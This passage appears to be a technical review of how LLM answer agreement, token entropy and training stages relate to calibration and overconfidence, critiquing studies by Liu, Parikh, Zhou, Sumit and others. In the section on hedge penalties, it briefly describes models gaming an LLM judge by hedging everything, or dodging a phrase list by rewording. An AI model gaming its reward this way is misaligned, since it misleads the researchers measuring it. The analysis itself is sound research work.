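Farquhar and colleagues claimed to detect only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with the random seed. When they asked one model for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, it sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Repeated sampling exposes that kind of error but, as they point out, not a misconception that a model learned in training and repeats every time. So disagreement among answers is a reason for doubt, but how far one can trust agreement depends on how many errors a model repeats.

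### Unanimous answers to TruthfulQA

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measures how often answers from Qwen3-14B, a recent open model, all agree. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions at a temperature of 1.0. The main grouping rule compares the answers' spelling instead of testing for entailment. By this rule, all ten answers fell into one group on 40.0% of the questions (the single-cluster rate).

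On those 316 questions, semantic entropy is 0 whether the answer is right or wrong. Every right answer ties with every wrong one, so the AUROC is exactly 0.500. This figure follows from the definition of AUROC and would hold even if only one of the 316 answers were wrong. Liu presents it as a result, but he discovered only how many questions it applies to.

The calibration question is how often these unanimous answers were right, and the published figures imply an answer. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.548 on all the questions and 0.572 on those with more than one group, and an LLM judge marked 54.6% of the answers as right. Only one division of the answers fits all these figures:

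| | Wrong | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 135 | 181 | 57% |
| Several groups | 224 | 250 | 53% |
| All questions | 359 | 431 | 55% |

Unanimous answers were hardly more accurate than the others. If we treat ten matching answers as a confidence of 1.0, the model was overconfident by about 43 percentage points on these questions.

Ten matching answers can't establish a confidence of exactly 1.0. A model that gives its main answer 90% of the time will produce ten matching answers about a third of the time, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. But if it gave that answer only 74% of the time, ten matches would occur just 5% of the time. The 57% figure is well below 74%, so the small sample can't explain most of the gap.

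The judge is a bigger source of uncertainty. It was a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters, and on 175 clear cases it agreed with labels based on TruthfulQA's reference answers 77% of the time (kappa = 0.487). If its errors were random, they would make the two groups look more alike than they are, and the true difference in accuracy between unanimous and divided answers would be about 8 points instead of the measured 4, which is still small.

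The choice of questions matters even more, because TruthfulQA targets misconceptions, which are errors that a model is likely to repeat. On ordinary trivia, unanimous answers are probably right far more often. Liu changed the questions, the models and the grouping rule together, so the fall from 0.790 in 2024 to 0.548 here doesn't show that semantic entropy has stopped working on newer models. In another of his tests, with Mistral-7B-Instruct and longer answers to 200 TruthfulQA questions, semantic entropy based on entailment reached 0.639.

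Unanimity also explains only part of the weak result. On questions where Qwen3-14B's answers fell into several groups, the AUROC was still only 0.572. Another cause may be that the spelling rule puts answers with the same meaning into different groups when their wording differs.

The study is a preprint by a single author, who tested open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. How often the largest commercial models repeat their errors is unknown from these data. The single-cluster rate also varied widely among the models he did test. On the first 200 questions, it was 28.5% for Qwen3-14B, 5.5% for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 1.0% for Mistral-7B. (Liu attributes the agreement mainly to post-training, on evidence from comparisons with base models.)

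### Doubt that sampling misses

Even when all ten answers agree, the model's token probabilities may still show some uncertainty. Suppose the decisive word has a probability of 0.95 in the answer to one question and 0.999 in the answer to another. Ten samples will all contain that word about 60% of the time for the first question and 99% of the time for the second, so both will often have a semantic entropy of 0. Token entropy can detect the difference between the two probabilities from a single answer. However, it also includes uncertainty about wording, such as the choice between "about" and "roughly", which has nothing to do with whether the answer is right.

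On the 316 unanimous questions, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best version of token entropy reached 0.724. Qwen3-14B solved 84.4% of the 500 problems Liu used and 93.2% of the half with the lowest token entropy.

The mathematics result is less impressive because answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.849, and adding token entropy raised it by only 0.002. Of the shorter half of the answers, 96.0% were correct. Harder problems probably led to longer solutions, more hesitation and more errors. On 200 TruthfulQA questions, adding token entropy to length also made no statistically detectable improvement.

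Liu reports that right answers had higher token entropy than wrong ones in 12 of the 24 TruthfulQA categories he examined, the opposite of what one would expect. He concludes that the model is "confidently wrong" on certain subjects. That may be true, but the categories contained only about 14 questions each. With seven right and seven wrong answers, a signal with no value would have an average AUROC of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.16, and would fall below 0.5 in about half the categories. The reversals could therefore be mostly noise, but they are still a good reason to test token entropy on a subject before relying on it there.

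Liu converted token entropy into probabilities by fitting a curve to questions with known answers, which reduced the ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.182 to 0.021. But the corrected probabilities had a Brier score of 0.247, hardly better than the 0.248 from giving every answer a probability of 54.6%, the overall accuracy. Like the stated confidence that Ghosh and colleagues tested, these probabilities had a low ECE mainly because they stayed near the average accuracy.

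Liu cites Semantic Energy, a 2025 method that samples several answers and groups them, but scores each group using the model's raw token scores instead of counting its members. On questions where all the sampled answers fell into one group, it reportedly improved AUROC by about 13%, from 0.500 to roughly 0.565. Liu didn't test it on his own questions.

### How the grouping rule sets the rate

The single-cluster rate depends on what counts as the same answer. Liu's main rule breaks each answer into pairs of neighbouring characters and divides the number of pairs two answers share by the number that occur in either:

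$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two answers go into the same group if $J$ is at least 0.4, even if a small difference between them changes the meaning. For example, "The target of sotorasib is KRAS G12C" and the same sentence with "G12D" share 31 of their 33 distinct character pairs, ignoring capitals. Their $J$ is 0.94, so the right answer and the wrong one would count as agreeing.

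One link is also enough to merge two groups. If ten answers split 5/5 between two meanings, there are 25 pairs with one answer from each side, and a single pair above 0.4 puts all ten answers in one group. An extra answer can therefore reveal a second meaning, but it can also create the link that merges two groups. This may be one reason why the rate fell only from 46% to 40% when Liu drew ten answers instead of three.

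The other rules in the study gave very different results for the same model. Embeddings are numerical vectors meant to represent a text's meaning, and Liu grouped answers whose vectors were similar enough. These are the rates for Qwen3-14B on a subset of 200 questions:

| Grouping rule | Single-cluster rate |
|---|---|
| Each answer entails the other | 6% to 9% |
| Character pairs, overlap of at least 0.4 | 28.5% |
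| Embeddings, similarity of at least 0.95 | 18.0% |
| Embeddings, similarity of at least 0.85 | 71.5% |
| Embeddings, similarity of at least 0.70 | 95.5% |

On all 790 questions, character pairs gave 40% and embeddings at 0.85 gave 79%. Liu takes the higher figure as evidence that the model says the same thing in different words more often than comparing spelling can detect. The figure could also be higher because embeddings merge answers with different meanings.

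An embedding summarises a whole text, so the subject and the phrasing that two answers share can outweigh the word on which they differ. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}.$$

Suppose the embeddings of two answers share a component with squared length 9, for the topic and sentence structure, and each has a separate component with squared length 1, for its decisive word. Their cosine is 9/10, or 0.9, if the separate components are at right angles, and still 8/10, or 0.8, if they point in opposite directions. A threshold of 0.85 would merge the first pair. Real embeddings don't divide so neatly, and we have no direct measurement of how often they merge answers that differ in one word, but the risk grows with the length of the shared part of the sentence.

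Entailment tends to err the other way. It handles the sotorasib example correctly, but an extra detail in one answer can split a group. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that sometimes gave a television service's launch date as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". The year doesn't entail the full date, so the model appeared uncertain. Liu found that even when embeddings put all the answers to a question in one group, only 19% of the pairs entailed each other, which he attributes to differences in detail. Without people's judgements of which answers mean the same thing, we can't tell how many answers the embeddings grouped by mistake.

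The share of questions whose answers all fall into one group also depends on the embedding model. On 50 questions answered by Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share was 78% with one embedding model and 92% with another. When answers were grouped by character pairs, it had been 1.0% for Mistral on 200 questions. The two embedding models also disagreed about which questions had more varied answers, and their numbers of groups had a correlation of only 0.033. Liu interprets this as two independent confirmations that answers are alike. But when nearly every question has one group, there is little variation to correlate, and grouping by embedding is a poor guide to which answers to doubt if different embedding models don't identify the same questions.

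A stricter threshold can only split groups, so the single-cluster rate has to fall as the threshold rises. In Liu's appendix, the rate measured by character pairs does fall, from 59% at a threshold of 0.2 to 28.7% at 0.6. The main text, however, reports rates that rise with the threshold for both character pairs and embeddings. The two passages can't both be right if they describe the same procedure, and the appendix is more likely to be correct.

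### Temperature and answer length

The single-cluster rate also depends on the sampling temperature. With five answers to each of 50 questions, Liu found a rate of 62% at a temperature of 0.3, 46% at 0.7, 42% at 1.0 and 38% at 1.5.

The cap on answer length had an even larger effect. In the main test, Liu stopped every answer after 40 tokens, or about 27 words. When he raised the cap to 100 and then 200 tokens on 50 questions, the single-group rate by character pairs fell from 32% to 10% and then 8%. Longer answers have more room for different details and different wording, and comparing character pairs can't distinguish between the two. In his summary, Liu reports that 33.5% of questions still gave a single group at 200 tokens, but he got that figure using embeddings and Mistral-7B-Instruct, so it isn't comparable with the 40% for Qwen3-14B.

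### When different answers look alike

Embedding similarity is hard to interpret even without a threshold for grouping answers, as the debate over *Artificial Hivemind* shows. Jiang and colleagues treated similarities above 0.8 as a sign of sameness, but some pairs of answers with different ideas also score above 0.8. The number of such pairs depends on how one identifies different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief.

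Schaeffer and colleagues grouped answers from 43 of the original models by idea, using two methods. For 15 prompts, a language model read the answers and labelled the core idea of each. For 50 prompts, a clustering program grouped the answers by their embeddings. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.70 by the first method and 0.72 by the second, compared with about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. Of the pairs with different ideas, 20% had a similarity above 0.8 by the first method and 32% by the second.

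In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61.2% of answer pairs had similarity scores above 0.8 even with a sampling method designed to increase variety, so ordinary sampling settings don't fully explain the excess similarity. The researchers describe their comparison with unrelated prompts as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

Labelling ideas directly gave a clearer result than averaging similarities. Jiang and colleagues had described the answers to a request for a metaphor about time as two visible clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 such answers and found rivers in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%. The answers were even more concentrated on one idea than the original description suggests, but they also included many rarer comparisons that it leaves out.

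They summarised the spread by raising $e$ to the power of the entropy, which gives an effective number of ideas. A 5/5 split gives 2 and a 6/3/1 split gives about 2.5. Among 617 answers from newer models that committed to one metaphor, the number was 1.86. These answers had one favourite idea and a few rare ones. An average similarity of 0.8 could reflect either this pattern or many mild rewordings of the same idea.

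The debate matters for calibration because researchers use the same tools to judge whether ten factual answers agree. Schaeffer and colleagues used a different embedding model from Liu's, so we can't apply their 20% to 32% to his threshold of 0.85. Each combination of embedding model and threshold needs its own test on answers that people have judged to be different.

### Knowledge, repeated mistakes and defaults

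Semantic entropy is 0 whenever all of a model's sampled answers have the same meaning, whether the model has learned the correct answer, repeats a mistake, or favours one of several good answers.

| | Knowledge | Repeated mistake | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, ten times out of ten | "Canberra" as Australia's capital | "Sydney" as Australia's capital | "Oak" as the name of a tree |
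| Right answers | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Would a different answer also be right? | No | Only "Canberra" | Yes |
| Agreement read as confidence | Justified | Overconfident | Not meaningful |

Distinguishing knowledge from a repeated mistake requires checking the answers against the truth. More samples from the same model won't help, since a model that answers "Sydney" every time will just give that answer again. Token entropy can help slightly, as on Liu's unanimous questions, but an AUROC of 0.603 is far too low to replace an answer key. Researchers should therefore report the accuracy of the unanimous answers separately, along with the share of all wrong answers that were unanimous, since a check based on agreement would miss those errors. Liu's figures imply that this share is 135 of 359, or 38%.

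A strong default can look just like knowledge. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, and 95% of the answers were "oak". The simplest way to identify a default is to ask the model for a different answer and grade it, which shows whether other answers would also be right. A model that said "oak" can correctly name a birch instead, but if it was asked for Australia's capital and said "Canberra", any other city will be wrong.

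Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompts can weaken such favourites without any training. They asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, first plainly and then with requests for something less predictable. With the plain prompt, the most common idea made up 48% of the classifiable answers. When they described the model as a poet who avoids clichés, or told it to avoid what most models would write, the share fell to about 34%. The number of different ideas didn't rise by a statistically detectable amount, so the prompts mainly reduced the favourite's share. This change reveals little about what the models know, because neither version of the request had a single right answer.

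Models can refuse by default even on factual questions. A model that answers "I can't help with that" ten times has a semantic entropy of 0 but has made no claim that could be right or wrong. Liu kept refusals in his data because TruthfulQA produced few of them, but he warns that they could inflate the single-cluster rate of commercial models with strict safety filters. Graders should count refusals separately before computing agreement.

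The same checks apply when a new version of a model gives less varied answers. Suppose the old version was unanimous on 200 of 1,000 factual questions and right on 180 of those. The new version, tested with the same temperature, answer length and grouping rule, is unanimous on 400, which doubles the single-cluster rate regardless of how many of those answers are right. If 360 are right, unanimous answers are as reliable as before and there are twice as many. If only 230 are right, their accuracy has fallen from 90% to 57.5%, and the new version is overconfident wherever users take repetition as a sign of knowledge.

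## Training experiments: do narrowing and overconfidence move together?

Comparing two finished versions of a model can show that the newer one hedges less or repeats itself more, but not why, because developers change many things between releases. Training experiments can isolate a cause. Researchers either compare checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved after each stage of training, or repeat the training with one step changed. If the step that removes hedges or narrows the answers also makes the model overconfident, a change in its text is some evidence about its calibration. That evidence is much weaker if the step causes one effect without the other.

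### Why preference training can remove hedges

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of overconfident wording in models at different stages of training, a reward model, and the preference judgements behind that reward model.

The first comparison covered three GPT-3 models (a base model, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with RLHF) and Llama 2 models before and after post-training, all answering multiple-choice questions. Most of the prompts asked for expressions of certainty or doubt. The base and supervised models hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the RLHF models did the opposite. Only the GPT-3 results separate the effect of RLHF from that of supervised fine-tuning. The comparison also counted expressions of certainty and doubt but not errors, so it can't show whether the RLHF models had become overconfident or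 just more accurate.

The reward model, an open one from the OpenAssistant project, scored answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Reward models usually treat a gap in scores as a prediction of which answer people will prefer:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

By this formula, if a plain answer scores 5.89 points higher than a hedged one, there is a 99.7% chance that people prefer the plain one.

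The annotators' judgements were much less lopsided than the reward model's scores. In the four datasets behind the reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, so a text with a hedge had about a 53% chance of being the rejected one. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators dislike doubt rather than favour certainty. Some of the hedged texts may have lost because they were vague or wrong. It isn't clear how such a small tendency became such a large gap in scores. The reason may be that two short answers about a capital differ in almost nothing but the hedge, whereas annotators compared longer texts that differed in many ways.

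A fair test should also separate right answers from wrong ones, since anyone who knows the capital has good reason to prefer a plain right answer to a hedged one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this, and states the order in which an unbiased reward model should score answers:

$$r(\text{right}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong}).$$

All the reward models in that study violated the last inequality, scoring unhedged wrong answers above hedged ones. Their accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer contained a hedge. So the bias that Zhou and colleagues found in one reward model still appeared two years later on a better test.

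Removing hedges matters because people tend to rely on answers stated without them. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions with the opening words of a chatbot's answer and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty, and looked up about 90% of the hedged answers. In another version, participants got feedback after each decision, and the chatbot expressed certainty in five wrong answers among the first 20 questions. In later rounds, where its wording was calibrated, these participants averaged 86%, compared with 98% for a group that had instead seen five needless hedges on right answers.

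### When hedging is a training target

The scores for the four kinds of answer determine when hedging pays. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of being right. Hedging costs it $r(\text{right}) - r(\text{right, hedged})$ if it is right and gains it $r(\text{wrong, hedged}) - r(\text{wrong})$ if it is wrong. Calling these the cost and the gain, hedging has the higher expected reward when

$$p < \frac{\text{gain}}{\text{gain} + \text{cost}}.$$

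With scores of 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, in the order above, the cost and the gain are both 0.2, so the model should hedge whenever $p$ is below 0.5. If the developer raises the score for hedged wrong answers from 0.2 to 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. A model whose confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1 would then hedge 71% of its answers instead of 50%, although its knowledge hasn't changed. With the reward models in *One Bias After Another*, the gain is negative. If they also score plain right answers higher than hedged right ones, a model trained on their scores never benefits from hedging, however unsure it is.

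Researchers have tried to move this threshold in both directions. The debiasing method in *One Bias After Another* made reward models more favourable to hedges on wrong answers. It also made them favour hedges more in general, though how much depended on how uncertain the model really was. Researchers would still need to test separately whether a language model trained on the corrected scores hedges when it is wrong. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) cites several 2025 studies that train language models to put their uncertainty into words, and notes that research on hedging doesn't separate performed hesitancy from genuine doubt.

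*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to write image captions, penalises hedges instead. A program searches each caption for phrases such as "possibly", "maybe" and "looks like". If it finds $n$ of them and the caption's free allowance is $n_{\text{free}}$, the reward changes to

$$R \cdot e^{-0.1\,\max(0,\; n - n_{\text{free}})}.$$

One excess hedge reduces the reward by about 10%, and five reduce it by about 39%. Longer captions can contain more hedges before the penalty applies, because it is meant to stop models from gaming the judge by hedging everything. But for captions of the same length, the penalty depends only on the number of hedges, so it is the same for a blurred photograph as for a clear one.

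After training that penalizes or rewards hedging, a hedge count mostly reflects the reward. A model can avoid the penalty in *ClaimDiff-RL* by replacing "probably" with "I would guess", if "I would guess" isn't on the list of penalized phrases, and a researcher using a similar list would wrongly conclude that the model had become more certain. A model rewarded for hedging can learn to hedge on the subjects that were difficult in training, and its hedging rate will look reasonable even if its hedges are misplaced on everything else. Evaluators need to test such a model on subjects that were not in its training, using a measure of hedging that doesn't depend on the same phrases. They also need the unhedged error share and the share of right answers with a hedge, since training can push the total count to almost any value.

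### Which stage narrows the answers

Studies differ on which stage of training reduces response diversity. Liu, who measured how often Qwen3-14B gives ten matching answers, attributes the reduction to preference optimisation. Parikh, who asked 105 models to name a tree, finds the largest change at supervised fine-tuning.

Liu compared three tuned models with their base versions on 200 TruthfulQA questions, again grouping ten answers per question by shared character pairs.

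| | Single-cluster rate | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, after all post-training | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Zephyr, base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Zephyr, after supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr, after preference optimisation | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Tülu 3, base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tülu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Tülu 3, after all post-training | 0.5% | 9.31 |

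Post-training clearly narrowed Qwen's answers, but there is no public checkpoint from after supervised fine-tuning alone, so nobody outside the company can tell which stage was responsible. Liu infers that preference optimisation was responsible, mainly because Zephyr's single-cluster rate went from 0.0% to 1.5% and then to 4.0%.

Those percentages represent zero, three and eight questions out of 200, so the difference between the last two could be due to chance. The average number of groups uses all 200 questions and is more reliable. In Zephyr, it fell by 0.65 during supervised fine-tuning and by 0.62 during preference optimisation, so the two stages contributed about equally. In Tülu 3, it fell by 0.44 during supervised fine-tuning and then rose by 0.29. Tülu 3's answers therefore became slightly more varied after preference optimisation, which Liu treats as a driver of narrowing in both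 models.

Token entropy divides the narrowing between the two training stages differently again. In Zephyr it fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.776 after preference optimisation, so the second drop was more than twice as large as the first. Liu argues that preference optimisation collapses response diversity while leaving most of the token entropy intact. But his own figures for Zephyr show token entropy falling by 34% in total and semantic entropy by only 13%, which suggests the reverse. The 13% is probably too low, because the base model's ten answers already formed 9.28 groups on average, close to the maximum of ten.

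For each of 96 categories, such as trees and tools, Parikh sampled 20 one-word answers from open models at each training stage. The table gives the entropy of each model's own answers, in bits. The last stage is reinforcement learning.

| | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
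| Tülu 3 8B | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for 88% of the total fall in the larger OLMo model and 73% in the smaller one. In Tülu 3, it accounts for the whole fall, and the later stages change almost nothing.

Part of this first step isn't a change in what the models prefer, because some of a base model's "answers" are stray words from text that never answered the question. Parikh checked this by comparing the probabilities the models gave to about six common answers in each category. The base models already ranked the answer most popular across the 105 models first in 56% to 68% of the categories, against 17% by chance. In the larger OLMo model, supervised fine-tuning strengthened this existing preference. The share stayed at 68%, but the popular answer's average probability relative to the other candidates rose from 0.44 to 0.58. A few answers, however, seem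 to come from fine-tuning. When asked to pick any word, the larger OLMo base model never said "serendipity" in 199 tries. After supervised fine-tuning, it chose that word 14% of the time. DPO reduced that to 7%, and reinforcement learning then reduced it to 2%.

The two studies overlap on Tülu 3, where both find that supervised fine-tuning narrowed the model's answers and that the later stages did not narrow them further. Their disagreement is therefore about whether the other models resemble Tülu 3, and they might not, because training recipes differ. Zephyr's preference optimisation used a single dataset of 60,000 judged pairs, while Tülu 3's used a curated mixture, corrected for the tendency to prefer long answers, and was followed by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Liu concludes that the amount of narrowing depends on the recipe.

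The choice of measure can also change which training stage appears responsible for the narrowing. The single-cluster rate barely changes until a model gives nearly the same answer every time. For example, a hypothetical model might have ten possible answers to a question, with one main answer and nine others that are as likely as each other.

| | Probability of main answer | Entropy | Chance that ten answers match |
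|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 3.32 bits | 0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 70% | 1.83 bits | 3% |
| After preference optimisation | 90% | 0.79 bits | 35% |

Entropy falls more during supervised fine-tuning, but nearly all of the rise in the chance that all ten answers match comes during preference optimisation. A researcher using entropy would therefore blame supervised fine-tuning, while one using the single-cluster rate would blame preference optimisation. Something like this may have happened in Qwen3-14B, where the final single-cluster rate was high. It can't explain the Zephyr result, because Zephyr's answers still formed eight groups on average.

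Neither set of checkpoints shows whether the narrower models were more overconfident. Liu's comparison of stages counts groups without checking which answers were right, and nearly any tree is a correct answer to Parikh's question.

### Variety among good answers

If a base model's answers include a lot of nonsense, losing variety may be an improvement. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* by measuring variety among good outputs. They gave Llama models at different stages of training 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs per task. Each task described the input but let the model decide what the program should do. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two valid programs counted as different if their outputs differed on any test. They also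 used 100 creative-writing prompts, with an LLM judge rating both quality and similarity.

The table compares models after preference optimisation or reinforcement learning with models after supervised fine-tuning only. The figures are Cohen's $d$, the average difference divided by the standard deviation. A positive number means the later-stage models scored higher.

| | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
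| Valid or good outputs | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Variety of word sequences | −0.83 | +1.48 |
| Variety of content, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Variety of content, counting quality | +0.77 | +1.54 |

Whether preference training narrows a model's output depends on what is measured. Content became less varied when the researchers ignored quality, but more varied when they took it into account. In stories, wording became more varied while content became less so, so measuring only vocabulary would have wrongly suggested that the ideas had become more varied too. The preference-trained models repeated themselves more among valid programs, but still produced more variety overall because more of their programs worked.

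The result for programs may be partly due to the scoring. The score is the share of pairs that count as different, and the formula as printed counts a valid program and an invalid one as different. Suppose a model writes ten programs and one works. Nine of the 45 pairs contain one valid and one invalid program, so the score is 0.20. If five work but all do the same thing, there are 25 such pairs and the score rises to 0.56, although the model has still produced only one working idea. The formula for stories doesn't have this flaw, and the result for stories was larger.

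Filtering by quality suits someone who wants many usable stories, but it would ruin a test of calibration. If a model answers "Canberra" six times and "Sydney" four times, the four wrong answers show the user that it is unsure. Removing them as low quality leaves six identical answers, which make the model look certain. Whether losing variety matters therefore depends on what the variety is used for, and Shypula and colleagues didn't test whether the lost variety had helped to identify errors.

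### Five rounds of self-training

In their self-training experiment, Sumit and colleagues measured both narrowing and calibration in the same models. In each round, Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 trivia questions, and the researchers fine-tuned it on its own answers for two epochs. They did this for five rounds and ran the whole experiment three times. The training data contained no judgements or correct answers, so any change came from the repeated self-training.

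Token entropy on the model's own answers fell by 60% over four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats. Accuracy and AUROC barely changed, while mean confidence on a separate multiple-choice test drifted to 0.049 above accuracy. To measure this drift, Sumit and colleagues fitted a single scaling factor on half of the test questions to correct the original model's extreme overconfidence. They applied the same factor to the trained model on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results.

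On the face of it, narrowing and overconfidence moved together. But self-training doesn't have to cause either of them. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with 0.4. Training on an A raises the score of A in proportion to 0.4, and training on a B lowers it in proportion to 0.6. If the training answers are drawn in the model's own proportions, the average change is

$$0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.$$

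The same holds for any number of answers, because the probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\bigr] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = 0,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.

The standard loop upsets this balance in two ways. First, it used top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens once the others add up to 95% of the probability. A token with a probability of 0.96 is then always chosen, so training only ever raises its probability. This affected 73% of the tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds. Second, the model trained on each answer twice. By the second pass, its probabilities had already shifted towards that answer, so the answer was no longer a fresh sample from them.

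Sumit and colleagues then changed the loop in different ways. Accuracy stayed between 56% and 58% in every version shown here.

| Change to the loop | Entropy left after four rounds | Confidence minus accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | +0.049 | 0.704 |
| Half of the answers, two passes | 60% | −0.003 | 0.721 |
| One pass | 79% | −0.017 | 0.727 |
| No training on tokens already predicted confidently | 48% | −0.019 | 0.714 |
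| Reward for higher entropy | 54% | 0.000 | 0.715 |
| No cut-off (one run) | 54% | +0.026 | 0.705 |
| Four samples per question (one run) | 54% | −0.094 | 0.746 |
| One pass, no cut-off (one run) | 101% | −0.073 | 0.703 |
| Two samples per question, no cut-off | 66% | −0.069 | 0.742 |
| Focal loss (less weight on confident tokens) | 88% | −0.132 | 0.742 |
| Half of the answers replaced with correct ones | 297% | −0.190 | 0.720 |

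Among the eight versions with three runs each, those that lost more entropy still tended to end up more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But you can't tell from the amount of entropy lost whether a model is overconfident. Training on half of the answers removed 40% of the entropy and left confidence almost exactly where it should be. The version whose entropy stayed flat became underconfident by 0.073, though this comes from a single run. Three versions each kept 54% of their entropy, but one ended up overconfident, one calibrated and one clearly underconfident.

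Sumit and colleagues suggest that training on tokens the model already predicts confidently raises its confidence, while giving more weight to tokens it predicts less confidently lowers it. The balance between these effects can differ between versions that lose the same amount of entropy. A simpler explanation is that entropy and confidence were measured on different tasks. Entropy was measured on short free answers to trivia questions, and confidence from the probabilities of the option letters on a multiple-choice test. Training could affect one more than the other.

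The focal loss and the versions with several samples per question discriminated best, with AUROCs between 0.742 and 0.746, but all of them were underconfident. They ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the standard loop did, but their confidence was further from their accuracy. The differences in AUROC are small, and Sumit and colleagues can't rule out that the focal loss helped only because it amounts to less training.

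How data are selected can matter too. In a single run, the researchers kept the half of each round's answers in which the model was most confident. Confidence ended up 0.046 above accuracy, compared with 0.003 below when they kept a random half. Filtering by confidence has been proposed as a remedy for model collapse, in which models trained on their own output gradually lose rare content, but in this test it preserved neither calibration nor entropy.

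Whether more varied answers accompany better or worse calibration also depends on the starting point. Replacing half of the model's answers with correct ones nearly tripled its entropy and made it underconfident by 0.190 relative to the calibrated start. Without the initial correction, the same training seems to improve calibration, lowering ECE by 0.072, because the original model was so overconfident that anything that reduced its confidence helped.

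Entropy did work as a substitute for known answers when recalibrating the model after training. After each round, Sumit and colleagues rescaled the model's confidence until the average entropy over the answer options matched that of the calibrated original. For every version but one, the resulting ECE was within 0.010 of the ECE from refitting on known answers. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on correct answers, rescaling lowered ECE from 0.247 to 0.057. But the method needed known answers to calibrate the original model, and it worked because accuracy hardly changed afterwards. If training had raised accuracy from 57% to 80%, restoring the old entropy would probably have left the model underconfident.

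The prompt allowed the model to express uncertainty but didn't ask it to. Sumit and colleagues didn't measure hedges or vocabulary, so their experiment can't show whether a reader could have noticed the drift in confidence from the answers.

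## Repeated rewriting and long conversations

In the self-training experiment, Sumit and colleagues changed the models' parameters by training them on their own answers. Text can also drift, and perhaps lose its hedges, without any change to a model's parameters. This may happen when a chatbot paraphrases a report that another chatbot has already paraphrased, or takes part in a long conversation in which every message builds on the last.

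Rewriting also makes the loss of a hedge easier to judge, because researchers can compare the paraphrase's level of certainty with the source's without knowing whether the claim is true. If a model paraphrases "the drug may reduce pain" as "the drug reduces pain", it has made an error, even if later trials show that the drug works.

### Comparing a rewrite with its source

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured this kind of error, which they call certainty distortion. If $c(x)$ is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change between a source $x_o$ and a model's version $x_M$ is

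$$\delta = c(x_M) - c(x_o).$$

Certainty distortion is the share of texts for which $\delta$ is not 0, and it can be split into rises and falls in certainty. In one example, a radiology report says an enlarged space behind the breastbone may be due to a chronic lung disease, among other possible causes. Qwen3-8B's paraphrase states that the disease is the cause.

The researchers found that existing scorers, which rate one text at a time, gave nearly all texts high scores and missed small shifts. They therefore had an LLM judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compare each source with its rewrite. The judge saw the two as "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which was the original, and chose one of five verdicts from "clearly A" to "clearly B". It judged every pair twice, once in each order. If the two verdicts agreed in direction but not in strength, the researchers kept the weaker one. If the verdicts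 pointed in opposite directions, they counted the pair as a tie.

To check the judge, Belem and colleagues had 129 people rate 240 of the pairs on the same scale. The raters agreed poorly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The mean rank correlation with the average of the other raters was 0.34 for a person and 0.47 for the judge. The judge therefore predicts the average reader better than a typical single reader does, but this is a modest standard because individual readers disagree so much.

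If the judge sometimes reports a difference where there is none, the measured share of distorted texts will be too high. But random errors would add about as many false rises in certainty as false falls, which would bring the ratio between them closer to 1. An imbalance between rises and falls is therefore better evidence than the total. This would not hold if the judge rated smooth prose as more certain, because swapping the order of the texts doesn't remove that bias.

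### More rises than falls

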